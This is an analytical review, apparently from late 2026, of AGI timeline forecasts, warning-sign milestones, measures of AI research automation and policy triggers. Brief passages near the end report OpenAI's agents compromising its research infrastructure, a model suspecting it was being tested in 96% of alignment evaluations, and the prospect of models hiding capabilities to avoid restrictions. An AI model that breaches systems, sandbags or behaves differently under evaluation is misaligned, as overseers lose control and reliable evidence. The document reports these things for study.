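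A few early forecasters based their predictions on the brain's computing power. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls the method's record surprisingly good compared with what others at the time probably expected. That is generous to Moravec, whose first date was wrong, and it is too early to judge Kurzweil and Legg, whose dates are still ahead.

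### Milestones in the researcher surveys

The surveys of AI researchers are a better test because they collected many people's forecasts for specific tasks. The table compares forecasts with outcomes for some of the clearer cases. Each forecast is the year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing the task, and "on time" means within a year of the forecast.

| Task | Forecast, with year of survey | What happened | Result |
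|---|---|---|---|
| Playing poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 (2016) | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | On time |
| Translating as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 (2016) | Language models could do it for the main languages by about 2023 | On time |
| Writing simple Python programs | 2024 (2016) | Models could do it by 2023 or 2024 | On time |
| Writing a good high-school history essay | 2026 (2016) | Models could do it by 2023 | Early |
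| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 (2016) | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in late 2025 | About 25 years early |
| Building a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 (2023) | Coding agents could do it by 2026 | Early |
| Beating the best people at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2019 (2016) | People were still winning in 2022 | Late |
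| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | About 2022 (2016) | No robot could do it by then | Late |

Of these eight cases, three arrived on time, three early and two late. The cases were selected, so the proportions mean little, but it is informative that the largest error by far was in mathematics and that one of the late cases is physical work.

Patrick Levermore, a forecasting researcher, scored the 2016 survey's task forecasts more systematically in early 2023. By his count, researchers had expected AI to achieve nine of the tasks by then, and it had achieved ten. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score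 to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. Up to early 2023, the survey was only modestly accurate but had no strong bias towards early or late dates.

Later surveys were not always more accurate. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers asked in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027, three years later than the 2016 respondents had predicted, although models could soon do so. The 2023 respondents moved the date to 2025, though AI may already have met the standard. At least part of the error apparently arose because many researchers did not know what the newest systems could do.

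### Superforecasters and specialists

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first results in 2025. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists had given it an 8.6% chance.

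On four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%. The specialists did better, but both groups badly underestimated progress. Across all subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate in the short term. General forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about AI, at least on these few questions.

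On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026, however, superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts did, perhaps because they had learned from results like these.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 settled the question more than 13 years before the deadline. (An OpenAI model's result on the Navier-Stokes equations had arguably done so already.)

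A single event can't show whether the cautious quarter were bad forecasters. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts. Still, the result somewhat favours the optimists. If one expert said 81% and another said 30%, the outcome was 2.7 times as likely on the first expert's view, so an observer who began with equal trust in the two should now put 73% on the first being closer to the truth.

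When the problem was solved is more informative than the fact that it was solved. If the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year, because 0.94¹⁵ is roughly 0.4. For the expert who said 30%, it is 2.4% a year, and even for the one who said 81%, it is only about 10%. A solution within about a year should therefore have surprised nearly everyone on the panel. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year an even lower probability.

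A longer run of questions would give better evidence of calibration. If a forecaster gave 60% to each of ten unrelated events and all ten happened, either she was underconfident or something with a probability of 0.6% occurred. But AI milestones are related, and one better training method might bring several of them forward at once. Ten early arrivals could therefore be little more evidence than two or three independent ones.

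### Forecasts a year or less ahead

Even short-range forecasts have missed in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year, which he had found reasonably compelling. They suggested that AI might by then have a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success, but GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of just over two hours. Progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but did not include the large jump that the arguments suggested.

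Participants in a separate forecasting survey for 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast felt much too conservative. The record in November was 27 hours. This was measured on a newer set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but her original median now looks very good. An early result that seems to refute a forecast may only reflect uneven progress.

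The expert panel's forecast for 80% success may have been less accurate. The median expert expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours in May. METR then went months without adding a model to its chart of time horizons, and it had no figures for some newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The highest published value can therefore understate what models can do.

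The November record of 27 hours is a time horizon at 50% success, but it can be used to estimate the horizon at 80% roughly. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was about 25 minutes, between a fifth and a sixth of its horizon at 50%. The same ratio would turn 27 hours into about five, well above the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours. The ratio varies between models, however, and a ratio of one-eighth would match the forecast almost exactly. The forecast was therefore probably too low, but not necessarily by much.

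The panel's forecast of when AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success looks more likely to be wrong. Even starting from 3.4 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would bring the task length to eight hours in spring 2027, earlier than any group's median forecast. The superforecasters' median, 2028, is the closest.

### The revisions of the *AI 2027* authors

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a future in which AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's pace had been similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman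 coder was 2030. The scenario was therefore not a firm prediction by all its authors, but it is still fair to compare its pace with events.

By January 2026 Kokotajlo's estimate had moved to about 2030. The AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, and the project attributed most of the change to better modelling rather than new evidence. In particular, the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

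The April 2026 update moved the median dates for an automated coder earlier again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, and the August update moved them slightly earlier still. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means a system that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

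The biggest reason they changed their minds was METR's assessment that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. In December 2025 they had lowered their assumption about how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it, and that assumption now seemed too low.

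Such a surprise may mean that either the model or the measurement was badly wrong. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, the same calculation attributes a factor of only about 1.2 to AI, which would be far less surprising. The revision is large and depends mainly on one uncertain estimate, so it could easily be reversed.

Forecasters are right to revise their dates in response to evidence, but shifts of about three years later and then about three years earlier within 20 months suggest that each median should have had a wide margin of error. The largest shift came from the forecasters' own modelling choices, which readers cannot see from a single published date.

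### Grading the scenario

The forecasters graded their own scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February. They estimated that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the pace described. Most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. The next grading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The table gives some of the individual results.

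| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| About $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October |
| Computer-using assistants appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find wide use | Largely correct |
| China combines its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
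| The leading company can protect its systems against major criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026 | Not yet, in the forecasters' view |

The overall percentage depends on how the forecasters combine the results. Seven of the first 15 measurable predictions were about compute, so they averaged by category to stop compute from dominating, which gave 65%. A plain average of the 15 gave 75%. The forecasters also found an error in the time-horizon graph they had originally published. Progress had been slightly faster than their model's corrected path but only 66% as fast as the path on the graph. They disclosed all this, but they were grading their own predictions, and someone else might have made different choices.

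The original model's prediction of AI time horizons for the end of 2026 looks much too high. On a typical path from the model, the time horizon at 80% success would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by then. If the true figure is now around five hours, it is between four and five doublings short. The gap is larger on real research tasks, where Naam's comparison shows the scenario's time horizons to be 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speedup of research by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI helps research a great deal without being able to complete long tasks alone, or one of the measurements is misleading.

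### Laboratory leaders' dates

Leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted advances too early. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Systems that year were better than most people at many things, but GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the psychometric test described earlier. A forum post, *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, lists Musk's more recent date for AGI as the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away.

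In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. By September 2025 this was clearly false of programmers in general, though Amodei soon said it was true of Anthropic and some of its customers. He had not specified whose code he meant. In January 2026 he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, a period that ends in January 2027. OpenAI's agents were still failing at about half of their two- to four-hour research tasks in October, so AI will probably not be doing that much of the work by then.

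Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. His forecast was partly right. Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025, but agents for everyday errands attracted few users.

Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but suggests that Anthropic should have defined it more precisely and added intermediate milestones, which would have let outsiders see much sooner whether the forecast was on course.

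### Do early benchmarks mean early AGI?

Researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants around 2050, but it did so in 2025. This is weak evidence that their dates for AGI are also about 25 years too late, because most definitions of AGI require every important ability, so the last one to arrive sets the date. If nine abilities out of ten arrive ten years early and the tenth arrives five years late, AGI arrives five years late.

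Benchmarks also tend to cover the easily checked work on which AI improves fastest, because test designers prefer problems that are easy to mark. Hong found that the two models leading Epoch AI's index of benchmark results both fell short of its employee standard on real work. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who spoke to MIT Technology Review about METR's November results, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks.

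Still, it is reasonable to move an AGI forecast earlier in response to these underestimates, though by much less than the error on the benchmarks. Compute, better algorithms and investment improve many abilities together, so whatever sped up progress in mathematics has probably brought other milestones closer. Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which depends on customers finding the products useful rather than on test scores. The adjustment should be smallest for definitions of AGI that include physical work, because the surveys' early dates for laundry were too optimistic.

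## Which precursor capabilities would give warning?

A precursor capability is one that should appear before AGI and can therefore warn that it is getting closer. In 2020 and 2021 researchers proposed seven of these as "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous air. By December 2026 AI had clearly achieved one of them, holding a substantive conversation, and had made partial progress on most of the others. Another indicator, the share of AI research that AI does, is now changing faster. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of their two- to four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March.

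### What a date leaves out

Two forecasters who both give AGI a 50% chance by 2040 may expect to see different progress by 2030. One might expect continual learning to arrive first and bring many other abilities with it, while the other expects slow gains across all abilities. They would then draw different conclusions from the same news.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) argue that expert surveys cannot show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. They also say that projects tracking AI progress record many recent results but make little attempt to work out which ones matter most for what comes next.

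A milestone is informative if it is much more likely to happen when AGI is close than when it is far away. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. She thinks a certain milestone had a 90% chance of happening by now if AGI is that close, and a 60% chance if AGI is further away. If the milestone has happened, her probability should rise only to 50%. If the 60% were instead 20%, her probability should rise to 75%. If the milestone has not happened, her probability should fall to 14% in the first example and 8% in the second.

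### Mapping which abilities depend on which

Cremer and Whittlestone first proposed their method for choosing milestones in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020). They assume that some abilities make many others possible, just as the training methods behind deep learning led to fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

The method begins with experts naming milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly what AGI requires, because few of them have studied that question. The organisers can then turn each of the limitations the experts name into a milestone. They should also consult researchers who study child development and animal minds, because they know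 the order in which mental abilities usually appear.

The experts next draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. They can use some arrows to mean something stricter, for example that the first ability is necessary for the second. Drawing the map together forces them to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken, and they can vote if they cannot agree.

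Finally, the group looks for canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that are the only route to something important.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone drew a map for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They define HLMI as AI that performs like an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks, a much lower standard than the one in the researcher surveys. The milestones came from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, and they call the map "far from definitive". The table shows the part of the map that they explain in words.

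| Milestone | What it should help to unlock |
|---|---|
| Abstract representations, whose parts a system can separate and recombine | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory, which a system can store, retrieve and revise | Continual learning, learning from changing data, reinterpreting old data, acting when rewards are long delayed, analogical reasoning |
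| Concept formation | Positing unobservables |
| Positing unobservables, such as number or another person's intentions | Causal reasoning |

The arrows on the map represent fairly intuitive dependencies. A system cannot store everything it sees in full detail, so it needs compact representations before it can have a flexible memory. If the results of its actions come much later, it has to remember what it did to learn from them. The map yields three canaries, or early warning signs: abstract representations, flexible memory and positing unobservables.

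### How the map looks in 2026

No agreed test shows whether a system has suitable abstract representations, so observers have to look for the abilities those representations were supposed to unlock. Language models write grammatically, and AI has helped to prove new theorems. If the arrows are right, models have acquired the representations, perhaps without anyone designing them. But this canary gives little warning, because the main evidence for the representations is the arrival of the abilities they were meant to predict.

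The map's prediction about flexible memory has held up better. In October 2026, lists of missing abilities still included both memory and continual learning, which the map places after memory. The arrow from flexible memory to analogical reasoning looks more doubtful. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, requires a system to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Sarma and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored roughly 85% in February 2026, although models of that period kept no lasting memory of their experience. Perhaps the context window serves as a flexible memory for the length of a puzzle. Even so, a model that could store and revise what it learned over months would be the clearest signal on this map, because so many of the remaining gaps depend on that ability.

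AI systems can partly posit unobservables, such as hidden causes. Language models discuss people's intentions fluently, but in 2025 they still did poorly at intuitive physics. GPT-6 Astra arguably failed in the same way when it misread missing answers in Epoch AI's test, because it did not account for a hidden cause, its own faulty set-up.

Cremer and Whittlestone expected such mixed results, since a poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several smaller ones. They also acknowledge two more basic problems. The method assumes a delay between a canary and the abilities that follow it, but the rest might follow very quickly once AI gains one ability. And a good map of the abilities AI lacks could help researchers build them sooner.

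### Etzioni's four canaries

A year earlier Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had proposed four canaries, or warning milestones, without a map. His article in *MIT Technology Review* argued that worries about superintelligence were premature while none of the four had been reached. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints the article with objections. The table compares his canaries with the systems of 2026.

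| Canary | State in December 2026 | Warning so far |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Fallen, by 2023 at the latest | Years of notice that progress was fast |
| Machines formulating their own learning problems | Partly fallen; AI designs and runs experiments, but people mostly choose the problems | Some, mainly since late 2025 |
| Self-driving cars at human level | Partly fallen; driverless taxis carry passengers, but only in limited areas | Little |
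| AI doctors | Partly fallen; AI can discuss symptoms and complications, but does not cover a doctor's whole job | Little |

In 2020 Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa couldn't answer. Working out what "it" refers to was then a standard test of common sense. One reader pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-2 had already raised the best score on such puzzles from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. The warning sign was already starting to appear when Etzioni described it as absent. Its eventual arrival was useful in one sense, because AI researchers brought their forecasts for HLMI forward by 13 years soon after ChatGPT appeared. But it gave little information about how much work remained, since models that could converse well still lacked many other abilities.

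Etzioni used "formulating learning problems" to mean what a teenager does when learning to drive. She decides that she wants to drive, plans her practice, notices that her parking is poor and works on it. AI agents can now do much of the later part, such as diagnosing a weakness in a model, collecting data and testing a remedy. People still mostly decide what is worth learning, so this warning sign has only partly appeared.

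Driverless cars and AI doctors are harder to interpret as warning signs. A company can improve a driverless taxi with detailed maps, extra sensors and years of work on driving alone, so its success is weak evidence of progress in AI generally. A complete AI doctor, by contrast, would need such a wide range of abilities that AGI would probably be very close by the time one existed.

The reply's main objection is that the canaries may leave too little time to prepare. Its author largely agrees that AGI would be near once they fell, and asks why anyone should wait until then to start preparing. Etzioni promised "ample time" to design off-switches and set limits, but he also described the canaries as turning points for the field. If preparation takes many years, a warning a year or two ahead is too late. The author compares Etzioni's position to cutting the budget for disease control until an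 outbreak has begun.

Englander (2020) offered a partial defence in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post from the same week, arguing that putting self-driving cars and AI doctors into use would first require solving smaller versions of the safety problem. Those solutions might not also work for AGI. The reply's objection is still strong, and it favours milestones that come early and affect many other abilities, rather than complete professions.

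### Five indicators from RAND

Sarma and colleagues chose the indicators in their RAND study based on what each indicator reveals about the main disagreements between forecasters. The last column of the table adds recent evidence.

| Indicator | What to monitor | What a change would bear on | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Tests that reward generalising over memorising | Whether current methods can produce real reasoning or have a fundamental limit | About 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in February |
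| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks automated, and AI's part in finding new directions | Whether AI could greatly speed up its own development | 46% of two- to four-hour tasks done unaided at OpenAI in October |
| Economic use | Productivity at different skill levels, use beyond pilot projects, national statistics | How far economic change lags behind capability | No clear effect in national statistics by early 2026 |
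| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still add capability | Whether scaling has reached diminishing returns | Runs costing $100 million to $1 billion in early 2026 |
| Security-relevant abilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Whether knowledge has become the ability to carry out an operation | Signs of "critical" cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra in August |

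Models improved at novel reasoning while the study was being prepared. Its table of indicators lists ARC-AGI-2 among the tests on which models were well below expert level, but another chapter reports a score of roughly 85%. Sarma and colleagues warn that a high score on one kind of puzzle may reflect practice with that format. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence of novel reasoning, because nobody could have trained a model on the answers.

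Economic use is likely to be the last precursor to give warning. It reflects how people work with existing tools, and studies usually test tools that newer ones have already surpassed. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, possibly because they were still learning to use them. That result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but it shows that AI tools can become much more capable before people produce more with them.

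Spending on compute has become harder to interpret. Anthropic's figures, discussed earlier, suggest that anyone tracking only the size of training runs would have missed much of the year's progress.

Security-relevant abilities changed quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described models as knowledgeable but limited in carrying out complex operations by themselves. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities under its risk framework. These abilities matter for safety whether or not AGI is close, but they are weaker evidence about when it will arrive, because a system could be an excellent hacker and still lack most of the abilities that AGI requires.

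### AI doing AI research

Of the five milestones, Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, because AI that improves AI could bring every other milestone forward.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A second report in November updated several of the figures, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* covers the earlier growth in the use of agents.

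| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Two- to four-hour research tasks completed unaided | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 |
| Median researcher's daily use of AI, at list prices | Just over $600 in mid-August 2026 | $2,400 in the November report |
| Agents' running time for each day of human work | Less than one working day before June 2026 | 3.1 working days in mid-August 2026 |
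| Median use of coding agents in the research department | Starting level in November 2025 | 56 times as high in June 2026 |

The first row is the most informative, because it measures finished work. The odds of success rose from about 0.3:1 to 0.85:1 in seven months, nearly tripling. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028. That extrapolation uses only two data points. Even 92% would not show that OpenAI had met its goal, because an independent researcher also has to manage projects that last months.

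The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI found a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If the two results were independent, agents would complete a project that needed one task of each kind without help only about a fifth of the time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that the heaviest users ran up bills of about $23,000 a day, so heavy use does not mean that agents can do everything.

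How researchers choose tasks could bias the success rate in either direction. They probably give agents the work agents are most likely to do well, which makes the rate look high. As agents improve, researchers also give them harder work, which makes progress look slow. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge the results and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Those cases may well have included more of the vague, open-ended tasks on which agents do worst.

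Agents also needed supervision. Over the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. But agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came.

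### Can AI choose good experiments?

An AI that could only write code would soon be held back by its lack of research taste, which includes the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design and interpret experiments. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. This kept the model's own coding skill from affecting the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

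The main score measures how much compute a model saves. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

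The quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. The acceleration in the compute score may come partly from the way the score works, because late improvements to a result can take a great deal of compute. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds a tenth of the expert's final score. A model then has to finish only 12% above the expert to reach the expert's result with 2.3 times less compute. On this hypothetical curve, if final results improved at the steady rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, the compute score would double about every eight months while models scored a quarter as high as the expert, and about every two months once they matched the expert.

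The compute score can change forecasts considerably. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The model's probability that gains in research taste alone could keep AI progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive and note that their tasks have quick feedback and easily checked results, which real research often lacks.

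TasteVal also gave models the problem to solve. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examined the earlier step of choosing a problem and planning the research, comparing more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that people later did in the same areas. The proposals fell well short of matching that research. The agents often chose similar problems for similar reasons, but their concrete approaches and research plans matched much less often. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

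Similarity to human research is an imperfect standard, since an excellent idea that no person pursued would count as a miss. Still, Epoch AI found the same weakness in models when it tested them on its own research work. AI now seems better at solving a research problem efficiently than at deciding how to approach a new one, which is why Etzioni's warning sign about learning problems has only partly appeared.

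### Why more automation may not mean faster progress

Automating one part of a job makes the remaining parts more important. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of research work and agents make it ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so a project takes 64% of the original time and research speeds up by a factor of about 1.6. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only about 1.7. OpenAI predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

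Ideas also seem to be getting harder to find, as an earlier section explained. If next year's advances require 1.6 times as much work as this year's, a 1.6-fold speed-up only keeps progress at its present pace.

Experiments need chips as well as labour. A researcher who directs four agents may produce four times as many proposals but still have to wait for the same computers. Experiments per active OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown considerably, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that OpenAI has not shown that the 3.1 days of agent time produce 3.1 times as much science.

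METR's assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic, discussed earlier, is the best evidence that automation is speeding up AI progress rather than just sustaining its pace. Measures of acceleration are much harder to produce than counts of tasks or agent hours, but only they can show whether AI is improving faster.

### How indicators fail, and possible remedies

Tests often become too easy within a few years. MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects, was released in 2020 as a difficult test of expert knowledge. GPT-3 scored about 43% then, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and later models clustered in the high 80s, so the test could hardly distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month or generate them during the test. The tasks in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal have no pass mark, and the best possible result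 is far beyond what an expert can achieve, so the test can still measure models much better than today's.

Questions can also leak into training data. When researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the test. Developers may also have legitimate access to the questions. OpenAI paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. Proposed remedies are to keep some questions secret, disclose who pays for a test, and have organisations outside the AI companies do the testing. Jaffe and Sherburn keep all of TasteVal's tasks secret, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair.

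Abilities may arrive in an unexpected order. Etzioni did not count the full Turing test as a canary, because he thought that passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived. If Chen and colleagues are right that today's systems would have satisfied Turing, AI reached what Etzioni considered the final milestone before it had mastered driving or medicine. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend consulting experts from many fields, marking uncertain arrows on the map and revising it as research advances. They would also accept some false alarms, since missing an important milestone is worse than watching an unimportant one. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking several abilities separately instead of waiting for a single threshold.

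The strongest models are often unavailable to outsiders. The version of Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was unreleased, and nearly all detailed data on research automation comes from the companies themselves. One remedy is to let independent evaluators test models under strict security before release. Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. Sarma and colleagues also want companies to record the automation of research in a standard format that they could share securely with governments. These records would have to be frequent. The share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled in seven months, and an annual review could miss most of such a change.

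Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so the figure mainly casts doubt on evidence about good behaviour. But the same awareness could affect tests of ability if a model had a reason to hide what it could do, such as avoiding restrictions that a high score would bring.

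Making tests more realistic helps only until models can detect the remaining differences from real use. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring ordinary work, where there is no test to detect, as OpenAI did when it classified its researchers' real sessions with agents. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking real-world performance because benchmarks become less useful over time. More directly, evaluators can find the internal signals that appear when a model detects a possible test, suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. This requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have.

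## How can monitoring guide policy when the date is unknown?

A government that does not know when AGI will arrive can still decide what it will do when AI reaches a particular level of capability. The level must be low enough to leave time to act. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to set up and must be ready when AI can do month-long tasks. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, work on it should start when AI can do tasks that take about five hours, a level AI had passed by March.

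### The argument for triggers

Informed forecasts of AGI range from the next few years to beyond 2100, and more debate is unlikely to settle the date. Preparation takes time, because governments have to pass laws, hire people who can test AI systems and negotiate with other countries. But some measures, such as strict limits on who may train a large model, would do harm if they came decades too early. A government can tie these measures to a trigger, a measured level of capability at which a stated action or review is due.

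Waiting until AI's effects are clear is risky. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that it is hard to foresee a technology's effects before people use it, and that afterwards it may be too late to change them. They want early warnings to prompt public debate, for instance through citizens' juries, as well as official action, so that a few companies and agencies do not decide the response alone.

Preparing only for the most likely future can fail too. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The resulting preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which occurred with COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead, so on most forecasts it would not include AGI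 until shortly before AGI arrived.

### What to do now and what can wait

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues separate policies useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. They also match each kind of policy to the kind of evidence that should prompt it.

| Kind of policy | Examples | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to understand AI | Government staff who can evaluate AI systems, tracking of capabilities, international forums | Now, on any timeline |
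| Research and industry | Research funding, training, computing infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Safety and security | Tighter controls on models that could help people make pathogens | When a model shows the ability, even before its release |
| Help for workers | Retraining, better unemployment insurance | When jobs or wages change, using systems built beforehand |

A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so evaluators need access to it before customers get it. Some support for workers can wait until job losses are visible, but some has to start earlier because governments need years to find the money and build retraining programmes. If AI automated office work quickly, comparable new jobs might not appear in time to make retraining useful.

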